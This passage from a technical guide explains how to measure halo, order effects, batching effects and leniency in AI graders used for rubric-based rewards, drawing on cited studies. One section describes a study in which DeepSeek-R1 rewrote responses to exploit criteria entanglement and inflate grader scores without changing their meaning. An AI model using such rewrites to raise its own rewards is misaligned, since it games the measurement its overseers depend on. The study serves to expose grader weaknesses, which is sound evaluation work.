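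A second test asked how well the criterion scores explained the overall verdict:

verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

Here f₁ to f₅ are the five criterion scores, and the β values are the weights that best predict the verdict. Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squared terms and interactions, but the scores still left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B when it reasoned first. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning and 87–91% without.

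Halo alone wouldn't produce this result, because if one impression determined all the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict very well. The prompt may partly explain it, since it told graders to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, so a single set of weights could not fit every verdict. Formatting also contributed. The software could not read between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments, depending on the setting, and recorded them as "no preference". But the failure rate for QwQ-32B was at most about 5%, so unreadable answers can't explain most of its 52%.

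The unexplained part matters most to builders who use an overall rating as the reward, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their best-performing method. Such a rating can depend on qualities that aren't in the rubric. A weighted sum of criterion scores avoids this, but any halo in those scores remains.

### Altering one quality at a time

The fourth step tests for halo more directly. The tester takes a good answer to the insulin question and deletes the explanation of how to use the cooling pouch. The cooling score should fall and the temperature score should stay the same. The tester then restores the explanation and changes one of the temperatures to an incorrect one. The grader should again score each version several times.

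Hu, Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024). They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects of a summary correlated more strongly with each other than human experts' scores did, and that its score for one aspect sometimes matched the experts' judgments of another aspect better than their judgments of the same aspect. To find out why, they had GPT-4 alter each of 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which aspects each change should affect.

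The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell after three of the changes.

| Change to the text | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A factual conflict lowered the grammar score from GPT-3.5 by 2.78 points, even though the grammar was still correct. This drop was about three quarters as large as the drop in the non-contradiction score. Spelling mistakes affected other scores less, which suggests that GPT-3.5 could partly separate grammar from the other criteria.

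The last row shows a different failure. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score, but the scores barely changed. A grader whose scores never change when the text is altered would appear to have no halo, so a builder should first check that the score for the altered quality changes, and then check that the other scores don't.

GPT-4 detected the intended changes more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Telling the graders to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about current graders, but the method still works. The results are also relevant to separate grading, because the graders scored one aspect per prompt and so the spillover did not depend on seeing several criteria together.

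*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to exploit halo, which it calls criteria entanglement, rather than isolate it. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite responses to take advantage of halo without changing their meaning. They counted a rewrite as successful if it raised the score by at least 0.5 points for creative writing or 10 points for role-play, and compared the success rate with the rate at which unaltered responses met the same threshold.

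| Grader | Writing, unaltered | Writing, rewritten | Role-play, unaltered | Role-play, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

In creative writing, the rewrites succeeded 14 to 26 percentage points more often than the baseline, with the largest increases for the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The increases were smaller in role-play, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-play graders judging each dimension independently. That may be right, but the role-play rubric also deducted points for specific faults, while the writing rubric was more holistic, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

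The test is also limited as evidence of halo because a rewrite that really improved one criterion would raise the total even without halo, and the success rate doesn't show whether the scores for other criteria rose too. A builder who borrows the idea should record every criterion score before and after the rewrite.

### Halo in reward models and their labels

Multi-attribute reward models learn their scores from human ratings, so halo can enter before training starts. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released about 37,000 responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released 21,362 responses rated on the same five attributes, from 0 to 4. The table shows how strongly the other attributes correlated with helpfulness.

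| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the increase for correctness to the quality of the newer responses. Almost all of these were coherent, so whether a response was helpful depended more on whether it was right. The annotation guidelines also defined helpfulness and correctness in overlapping terms, which would make the two ratings correlate even for careful raters.

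Differences in how the ratings were collected could also have contributed. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three and kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. Combining several people's ratings reduces the random error that lowers correlations. It also reduces halo specific to one person, but not halo from an impression that all three share.

The low figures for complexity and verbosity don't rule out halo. Both criteria describe style, and a rater who likes a response has no obvious reason to call it complex or verbose. A better test would compare the correlation within one annotator's ratings with the correlation between two annotators' ratings, as in the job-performance research.

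Raters' impressions could also depend on features they weren't asked to judge. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 responses to which 1,396 people had given overall ratings. Length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities participants had been asked about, such as factuality. If the same people had rated each quality separately, a preference for longer answers could have raised several scores at once. Length is an unlikely source of halo in HelpSteer2, though, because its correlation with helpfulness was only .08.

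A reward model trained on such labels reproduces their correlations. Wang and colleagues' model converts each response into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and one linear layer turns that into five scores:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The representation h is the same for all five attributes, and only the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ differ. If the training labels for helpfulness and correctness are nearly identical, the model will tend to learn similar weights for both. Different weights can pick out different information from h, so sharing it doesn't force the scores to agree, but the labels must differ enough between attributes for the model to learn such weights.

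Wang and colleagues then combined three of the scores into a reward for training a policy: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Suppose a good general impression adds half a point to both helpfulness and correctness. The reward rises by 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.8) = 0.725, compared with 0.4 if the same error affected only correctness. (In training, they also rescaled the combined score.)

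Some developers link the scores more closely on purpose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained an overall preference score and several attribute scores on one shared representation. They proved that, under certain conditions, the overall score sets a floor under the average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

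Here c and ε are nonnegative constants. When c is above zero, a response with a higher overall score has a higher guaranteed minimum for its average attribute score, though one attribute can still score badly. They present this as an advantage, because preference data is plentiful and attribute ratings are expensive. A general impression would produce the same pattern, and the theorem can't show whether the link is an error, since good responses usually do have good attributes.

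A representation may also lack the information needed to score an attribute separately. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict six qualities of a response from the representations of frozen reward models. In tests with two possible answers, the classifier for UltraRM-13B was right 74.5% of the time on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. A harmlessness score computed from that representation would have to rely largely on other features of the response. However, five of the six tests used HelpSteer ratings as the correct answers, so a model could do well on them partly by learning the raters' halo.

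Reward models with separate attribute scores are still in use, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) evaluated three of them alongside newer AI graders. These models produce every score in one pass through the network, so separate calls can't reduce halo. A builder can still test for it by adding a factual error to an otherwise unchanged answer. If the coherence score falls as well as the correctness score, the reward model has halo, whether it came from the raters or from training.

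## Measuring order effects in an AI grader

An AI grader scores the criteria for a response one after another, and if the builder puts several responses into the same context (the text the model is given plus what it has written so far), it scores those one after another too. In either sequence, an earlier score can shift a later one towards it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast).

Assimilation would explain why response C's cooling score rose from 6 to 8 when it followed the temperature criterion. Contrast might instead lower it to 5, because the explanation looks vague beside the exact temperatures. If C followed an excellent response, assimilation would raise its scores and contrast would lower them. Within a response, assimilation is one cause of halo, while contrast makes the criterion scores agree less, so it can hide halo.

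### Order effects in human raters

In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020), 11 newly trained Korean raters scored 30 English essays on a seven-point scale. They scored content, organisation, vocabulary and language use in that order in one session, in reverse order in another, and in a random order in a third. The software showed one criterion at a time and did not let raters change earlier scores.

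| Order | Average correlation between criteria | Average variance of an essay's scores | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | .76 | 0.66 | 4.68 |
| Reverse | .79 | 0.56 | 4.36 |
| Random | .74 | 0.59 | 6.44 |

Kim concluded that random order slightly reduced halo, based mainly on the separation index. This index estimates how many levels of difficulty the raters distinguished among the criteria. The index is weak evidence of reduced halo, because raters can be harsher on one criterion than on another and still show halo. The correlations barely changed, and the essays' scores varied most in the standard order, which would suggest that this order produced the least halo. The effect on average scores is clearer. Organisation averaged 3.26 in random order, compared with 3.47 and 3.49 in the other two orders.

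Kim's explanation is still useful for designing a test. Content and organisation are similar criteria, as are vocabulary and language use. The standard and reverse orders both keep each pair adjacent, while a random order separates any given pair half the time. If a score influences the next one mainly when the two criteria are similar, a builder who compares a list only with its reverse could miss the effect.

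A criterion's position can also matter even when earlier scores have no influence. Kim cites an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim in which raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the scoring sheet and least at the rightmost.

Studies of successive responses have found both assimilation and contrast. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, found assimilation in scores from a high-stakes 2011 Chinese exam. In such data, neighbouring essays may get similar scores because they come from the same school and are of similar quality. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, describe a study by Scholer and colleagues that found contrast. People judging documents' relevance to a search gave higher ratings if they had first seen documents of low relevance. The human evidence therefore doesn't predict which direction an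 AI grader's scores will move.

### How earlier scores enter later ones

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If a grader scores K criteria in a single call, the probability of a particular set of scores is:

p(s₁, …, s_K | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(s_K | x, s₁, …, s_K₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, including the response and the rubric, and s₁ is the first score the grader writes. Each later score depends on x and all the scores before it. If the grader explains each score, later scores also depend on the earlier explanations.

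The formula allows earlier scores to influence later ones but doesn't prove that they do. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested this by asking models six related yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport, about each of 120 subjects. Each test had two versions that differed by a single token, so only that token could explain a difference in the model's later answers. The influence ran mostly through one direction in each model's internal representation, and neutralising that direction left at most 17% of the effect.

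Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade batches of 25 student answers or social media comments. Just before a model judged a chosen item, they replaced the model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch but left all the texts unchanged. This changed 7–23% of the decisions. Lowering the model's own earlier verdicts by one level changed 8–54%.

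The order of the texts also had an effect separate from that of earlier verdicts. When Xie and Alanwar reordered the rest of the batch, 4.0% of decisions on the first item changed, even though the model had not yet written any verdicts. For later items, 9.9–11.8% of decisions changed.

### What happens when the criteria move

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one call. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, while those of human experts correlated at .315. Stureborg and colleagues attributed GPT-4's high correlation to anchoring, in which an earlier score pulls a later one towards it.

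But a general impression could produce the same correlation. The comparison with experts also exaggerates the difference, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with any others. A second experiment tested order more directly by moving coherence down the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement with the experts on coherence (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation) was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when second, .359 when third and .368 when fourth. The decline is small, and lower agreement doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell.

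Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured order effects directly in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They tested six open-weight graders on 96 stories from HANNA, scored on six criteria, and 400 summaries from SummEval, scored on four. Both datasets include human ratings, and each criterion had a five-point scale.

To vary the order, they repeatedly moved the first criterion to the end of the list, then did the same with the reversed list. This gave 12 orders for HANNA and 8 for SummEval, and each criterion appeared in each position exactly twice. They then used a Friedman test, which ranks each response's scores across the positions and checks whether some positions consistently rank higher.

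A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The table shows the largest difference between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions. It also shows how well the scores correlated with human ratings when Xu and colleagues used one fixed order and when they averaged over the rotated orders.

| Grader | Largest gap, HANNA | Largest gap, SummEval | Human correlation, HANNA (fixed → rotated) | Human correlation, SummEval (fixed → rotated) |
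|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | .201 → .290 | .399 → .433 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.54 | 0.46 | .300 → .323 | .400 → .421 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.77 | 0.80 | .244 → .263 | .423 → .444 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.79 | .330 → .337 | .445 → .451 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 0.29 | .338 → .381 | .455 → .486 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.44 | 0.61 | .347 → .354 | .483 → .507 |

The direction of the order effect depended on the grader and the criterion. Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B was almost unaffected by the order of the levels on a scale, but the order of the criteria still changed its scores.

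Rotation raised the correlation with human ratings in all 12 comparisons, though the increase was statistically significant in only six. The graders with the largest gaps didn't gain the most. Qwen3.5-9B improved by only about .02 on each dataset, while GPT-OSS-20B, with gaps half as large, improved by .09 on HANNA. If a criterion's position adds the same amount to every response's score, it changes the average score but not the correlation.

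Xu and colleagues gave each method the same number of readings, so a response from HANNA received 12 scores per criterion whether the order was fixed, rotated or random. Rotation should therefore gain no advantage merely from averaging more scores. But the graders ran at temperature 0, where they almost always pick the most likely token, so repeating a fixed order gives nearly the same scores each time. Rotation may have helped partly by averaging out random variation in the grader's scores across different prompts. Random orders did as well as the exact rotation, with correlations within .02 of each other.

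Order also affects commercial models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reordered nine criteria for judging business ventures. The average score changed significantly on all nine for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on five for GPT-5 and on four for GPT-5-mini.

The order of yes-or-no criteria can change how often a grader marks them as met. Zhang and colleagues found that joint grading made a 3-billion-parameter grader more likely to answer "met" at every position in the rubric, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle positions than near the end. If rubric writers tend to put certain kinds of criteria first, some of this difference could come from the criteria rather than their positions. Rotating the criteria through all the positions rules out this explanation.

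### An audit with four criteria

Suppose the insulin rubric has four criteria (temperatures, cooling, packing and clarity), each scored from 0 to 10. The table below orders them in a balanced Latin square, the arrangement Kim gave to a separate group of expert raters. Each criterion appears in every position once and directly follows every other criterion once. The last column shows invented average cooling scores over 100 responses.

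| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average cooling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperatures | Cooling | Packing | Clarity | 6.1 |
| 2 | Cooling | Clarity | Temperatures | Packing | 6.3 |
| 3 | Clarity | Packing | Cooling | Temperatures | 5.5 |
| 4 | Packing | Temperatures | Clarity | Cooling | 6.1 |

The audit has five steps:

1. Choose about 100 responses, including many that are strong on some criteria and weak on others.
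2. Grade each response three times in each order, using a new call every time. This takes 1,200 calls. Tell the grader to score the criteria in the listed order, and check that it does.
3. For each criterion, average the scores by place and compare them with the overall average. Cooling averages 6.0 overall and 5.5 in third place, so its score there is 0.5 too low relative to its own average.
4. Run a Friedman test on each criterion, using each response's average score in each place.
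5. Compare the differences between orders with the differences between repeated gradings in the same order, which show how much the scores vary by chance.

If every prompt has its own rubric, the builder can subtract each criterion's average from its scores and then pool the differences by the criterion's position in the order. For yes-or-no criteria, the builder should count how many verdicts change, because a small effect on the underlying judgment can change many of them. Xie and Alanwar calculate that when half of the verdicts are positive, two different contexts will give different verdicts 4.5% of the time if context accounts for 1% of the variance in the underlying score, and 14.4% of the time if it accounts for 10%.

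For a single criterion, the four orders can't separate the effect of its place from the effect of the criterion just before it. Cooling is third only in order 3, where it comes directly after packing, so its low score there could come from either. Averaging the results for all four criteria helps, because each place then has four different predecessors. To study cooling alone, the builder can run all 24 possible orders. The rotations that Xu and colleagues used balance the places but not the predecessors, since with six criteria each one comes directly after only two of the other five.

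To reduce order effects, the builder can grade each response with the criteria in several orders and average the scores. Nobody has established how many orders are enough. Xu and colleagues varied the order of a scale's levels instead, and found that three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Three to five random orders are therefore a sensible starting point for criteria. If the effects of different orders are independent, averaging over four orders halves the standard deviation of the order error.

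Using one random order per response needs no extra calls, but without averaging it only turns a consistent error into a random one. This could harm group-relative training, because two equally good responses might get different rewards if they were graded in different orders. Giving every response in a group the same order, or the same set of orders, avoids this problem. Grading four criteria jointly in four orders takes as many calls as grading each criterion separately, and separate calls remove criterion order altogether.

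### Separating position from carry-over

A position effect depends on where a criterion comes in the order. For example, the third criterion might get a lower score whatever the earlier scores were. In carry-over, an earlier score affects a later one, so a high score for temperature might raise or lower the score for cooling that follows it. Comparing average scores by position can miss carry-over completely, because increases for some responses can cancel out decreases for others.

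A test for carry-over can reuse orders 1 and 2 from the audit. In order 1, cooling comes directly after temperatures, and in order 2 it comes first. The builder subtracts each response's cooling score in order 2 from its score in order 1, then relates the change to the response's temperature score:

change in cooling score = a + b(t − t̄) + error

Here t is the response's temperature score and t̄ is the average across responses. The temperature score should come from a separate call, because in a joint call it could itself depend on the cooling score. The constant a is the change for a response with an average temperature score, and b measures how much the change depends on the temperature score. A positive b means assimilation and a negative b means contrast.

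This invented example shows two graders, one with only a position effect and one with only carry-over.

| Response | Temperature score | Change in cooling score, position effect | Change in cooling score, carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Second | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third | 8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fourth | 10 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Average | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |

The grader with a position effect has a = −0.5 and b = 0, while the grader with carry-over has a = 0 and b = 0.25. Comparing average scores by position would not reveal the second grader's bias, even though it scores the cooling advice too low in responses with poor temperatures and too high in responses with good ones.

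A positive b might also arise because the grader relies more on its general impression for later criteria, so it doesn't prove that the written score caused the change. A builder who runs an open-weight grader can test this by stopping the output just before the cooling score, changing the temperature score, and letting the grader continue. The response, rubric and order stay the same, so a consistent change in the cooling score must come from the edit. The replacement should be a score the grader might plausibly have given, since an absurd one could affect the grading in other ways.

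If a commercial model doesn't allow such edits, the builder can put an earlier score in the prompt instead. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. The prompt described each text as a revision and included a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. The average score fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller test on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect.

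The models may have reacted to learning that the text had already failed, so the result is not clear evidence of assimilation. In a closer look at GPT-4.1, a prior score of 1 had much the same effect as a prior score of 3. A better test would use high scores as well as low ones. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), for example, found that feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration tested.

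Rotation corrects carry-over less well than it corrects position effects. Suppose b is 0.25 for every pair of neighbouring criteria, and only the score directly before matters. In the four orders above, cooling comes first once and directly after each of the other criteria once. Averaging reduces the influence of the temperatures score on the cooling score from 0.25 to about 0.06, but the packing and clarity scores now each have the same influence. The averaged cooling score still moves towards the scores for the rest of the response, much as it would if the grader had a general impression.

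### Several responses in one context

Most rubric pipelines grade each response in its own call, so one response's scores can't affect another's. They can when a builder saves money by grading several responses in one prompt or one continuing conversation. A GRPO group is tempting to batch because its responses share a prompt and a rubric.

Chen and colleagues' experiment offers a simple test for order effects. They asked four models to rate the relevance of search documents from 0 to 3, placing documents that deserved a 2 after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B showed contrast, scoring the same documents lower after highly relevant ones. Llama 2 70B showed contrast only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it showed slight assimilation, the opposite effect. A builder could likewise have a grader score the same response after three excellent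 responses and again after three poor ones.

This test compares two histories, which is safer than comparing a history with none. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The usual answer changed in 15.3% of cases, and 5 earlier judgments had as much effect as 50. By the paper's formula, "no" became about 11 percentage points less common after mostly "no" histories and 10 points less common after mixed ones, while "yes" became 5 points more common after mostly "yes" histories. These are all shifts towards "yes", although Temkit describes the overall shift as towards "no". Token probabilities from two of the models also moved towards "yes" after both "yes" and "no" histories. On these figures, having any history affected answers more than what it contained.

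A response's position in the batch can also affect its score. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave passages far lower scores in a batch than one at a time, except at the very start of the batch. Splitting the list into smaller batches produced a new peak in scores at the start of each one. GPT-4o's batch scores stayed close to those it gave single passages.

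Accuracy checks can miss these effects. When Xie and Alanwar assigned the same comments and student answers to new random batches, 11–22% of decisions changed, compared with at most 8.4% for trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. Yet batching hardly changed how well the models' scores separated positive from negative human labels. Some decisions moved towards the labels and others away.

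Rotation helps less with batches than with criteria. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch still left 52–60% of the changed decisions, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. Xie and Alanwar and Temkit both recommend grading each item in a fresh context. This need not cost much more if the instructions and rubric come before the response, because the provider can store and reuse that text. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI charged at most a tenth of the normal input price for stored text on their current models, although the text had to be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model.

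## Measuring leniency and severity

A builder can find order effects by comparing a grader with itself, but measuring leniency and severity takes reference scores, such as the average of several experts' scores for the same responses on the same rubric. The simplest measure is the offset:

offset = average of (grader's score − reference score)

A positive offset means leniency and a negative one means severity. It is best to calculate a separate offset for each criterion, since a grader can be lenient on tone but severe on accuracy.

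A correlation with human scores can't show whether a grader scores everything too high or too low by the same amount, because correlation uses only the difference between each score and the grader's own average. Halving all those differences doesn't change the correlation either.

| Answer | Reference score | Severe grader | Compressed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 4 |
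| Third | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Offset | | −1 | 0 |
| Correlation with reference | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A grader that uses too little of the scale might give the worst answer two points too many and the best answer two too few. These errors cancel, so its offset, or average error, is zero. The compression can still be detected by fitting a line that predicts the grader's scores from the reference scores. Compression gives the line a slope below 1, although random errors in the reference scores also lower the slope.

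Rounding the reference scores can change how severe or lenient a grader appears. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the average of several raters' scores, rounded to a whole level, as its reference. For one set of learner essays, nearly half of the averages fell exactly between two levels. One grader scored 0.46 levels too low when the researchers rounded halves up, and almost exactly right when they rounded halves down. Against the unrounded average, which is the safer reference, it scored 0.23 levels too low.

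### How far apart graders can be

Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay graders found large offsets. The table shows results for five of the graders on the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the human scores.

| Grader | Offset | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 |
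| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe graders were 219 points apart, or about 44 points on each of the five criteria, more than one 40-point step. Yet all 12 correlations were between .47 and .56. A builder who chose the grader with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points too low on average.

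The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the raters. If those raters were too generous, every grader's offset would be too negative by the same amount, but the 219-point spread would not change.

Trained human raters differ far less than AI graders. Two trained raters scored each of the English essays, and their averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, compared with a spread of 15–33% among the 11 AI graders. This exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 graders will usually be further apart than two raters. Standard deviations avoid this problem, and by that measure the AI graders' offsets still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

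Graders also differ in leniency on work other than essays. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), five graders scored how well coding agents judged when to stop, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average scores ranged from 2.63 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 3.65 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a gap of about a third of the scale. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave higher average scores than four other graders on all five criteria. These comparisons show which graders are more lenient, but not which are closest to a human standard.

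An offset measured on one task may not apply to another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English ones too low by 19% of the score range. When Sunkavalli replaced the five Portuguese criteria with a single overall score, the graders' offsets on the same essays changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

### When a grader avoids the ends of the scale

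Sunkavalli's graders scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. This looks like severe compression, but random error in the human scores could produce some of it. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the rater overrated, and an accurate grader would score those lower.

The English essays allow a better test because they have a second rater, whose errors should be independent of the first's. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the AI graders with the second rater. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 graders became harsher relative to the second rater as essay quality rose. A third set did not show this pattern, and on the fourth, which contained long narratives, most graders became more generous as quality rose.

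In psychology, central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied it with a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock. Clinicians score each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 scored 597 drawings, about 100 from each level, with three prompts.

| Prompt | Average error | Correct when the true score was 0 | Correct when the true score was 5 |
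|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

When GPT-5 had only the rubric, 92% of its scores were within one point of the clinician's, but this figure does not show how often it missed scores at the top and bottom of the scale. Adding scored examples helped, mainly at the top. Removing the clinical terms made the scores worse, which is evidence against the idea that medical language had made the model cautious.

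Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because a wrong score for a drawing that merits a 0 must be too high, and one for a drawing that merits a 5 must be too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on clinicians' scores. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the image model on 25.6%, so central tendency probably explains only some of GPT-5's errors of this kind.

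GPT-5 also seems to have had different problems at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved one and to only two of those that deserved a 1, so it could partly tell these levels apart but was biased against giving the lower score. At the top, it probably couldn't tell the levels apart, because it gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias against the extreme score too, since GPT-5 was clearly able to give a 5, but that bias alone would still leave more 5s among the better drawings. A formula that corrects for such a bias can't separate drawings that the grader didn't distinguish.

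### Correcting scores with a calibration set

Sunkavalli tested several corrections, each fitted on a small set of human-scored essays and then checked on 400 others. The simplest subtracts the grader's average offset from every score. A linear mapping also rescales the scores:

corrected score = a + b × grader's score

The table gives the typical error on the Portuguese essays, averaged over the graders.

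| Correction | Essays used to fit it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear mapping | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the human distribution | 100 | 178 |

Subtracting the offset gave most of its possible improvement with only ten essays. The linear mapping was slightly better, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Matching the full distribution of human scores did worse, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting.

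Even the best correction left a typical error of 154 points. Giving every essay the average human score would have produced a typical error of about 180, the standard deviation of the human scores. Part of the 154-point error comes from the human scores themselves. Averaging repeated calls doesn't remove the rest, because it makes a grader's scores more consistent without bringing them closer to the human ones.

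The effect of removing an offset follows from a simple relation:

typical error² = offset² + remaining error²

For Sonnet 4.6, this gives a remaining error of √(243² − 189²) ≈ 153 points, the smallest of the 12 graders. For Llama 3.3 70B, it gives √(183² − 30²) ≈ 181, the largest. A builder with a calibration set should therefore compare graders after correcting their scores, because the most severe grader may then be the most accurate.

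An offset that is the same for every response cancels out in group-relative training, but it still matters when a score has to meet a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli subtracted the model's offset, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which reduced total errors from 57% to 26% of essays.

Each criterion and type of task needs its own correction. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found good support for a linear correction in retail conversations, where AI and human scores correlated above .9, but warned against applying one correction everywhere.

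### Detecting a change of model version

A new version of a model can be much more lenient or severe than the previous one. On the Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite, Llama 4 Maverick graded 71 points lower than Llama 3.3, and Opus 4.6 graded 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a provider switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 during a project, scores would fall by 133 points even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

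Sunkavalli's monitor has both versions score the same 20 essays, three times each, and applies a paired t-test to the differences. That was enough for at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the change between the two Opus versions needed about 100 essays. This is because the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays. With 20 essays, the standard error is at least 47 / √20 ≈ 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors from zero.

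Detecting a shift doesn't require human scores, but correcting the new version does. A fresh calibration set of 100 essays removed the 133-point shift on average, and the remaining shift was within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. It is worth scoring the monitoring set before any update is due, since a provider may withdraw the old version with little warning.

### Leniency on yes-or-no criteria

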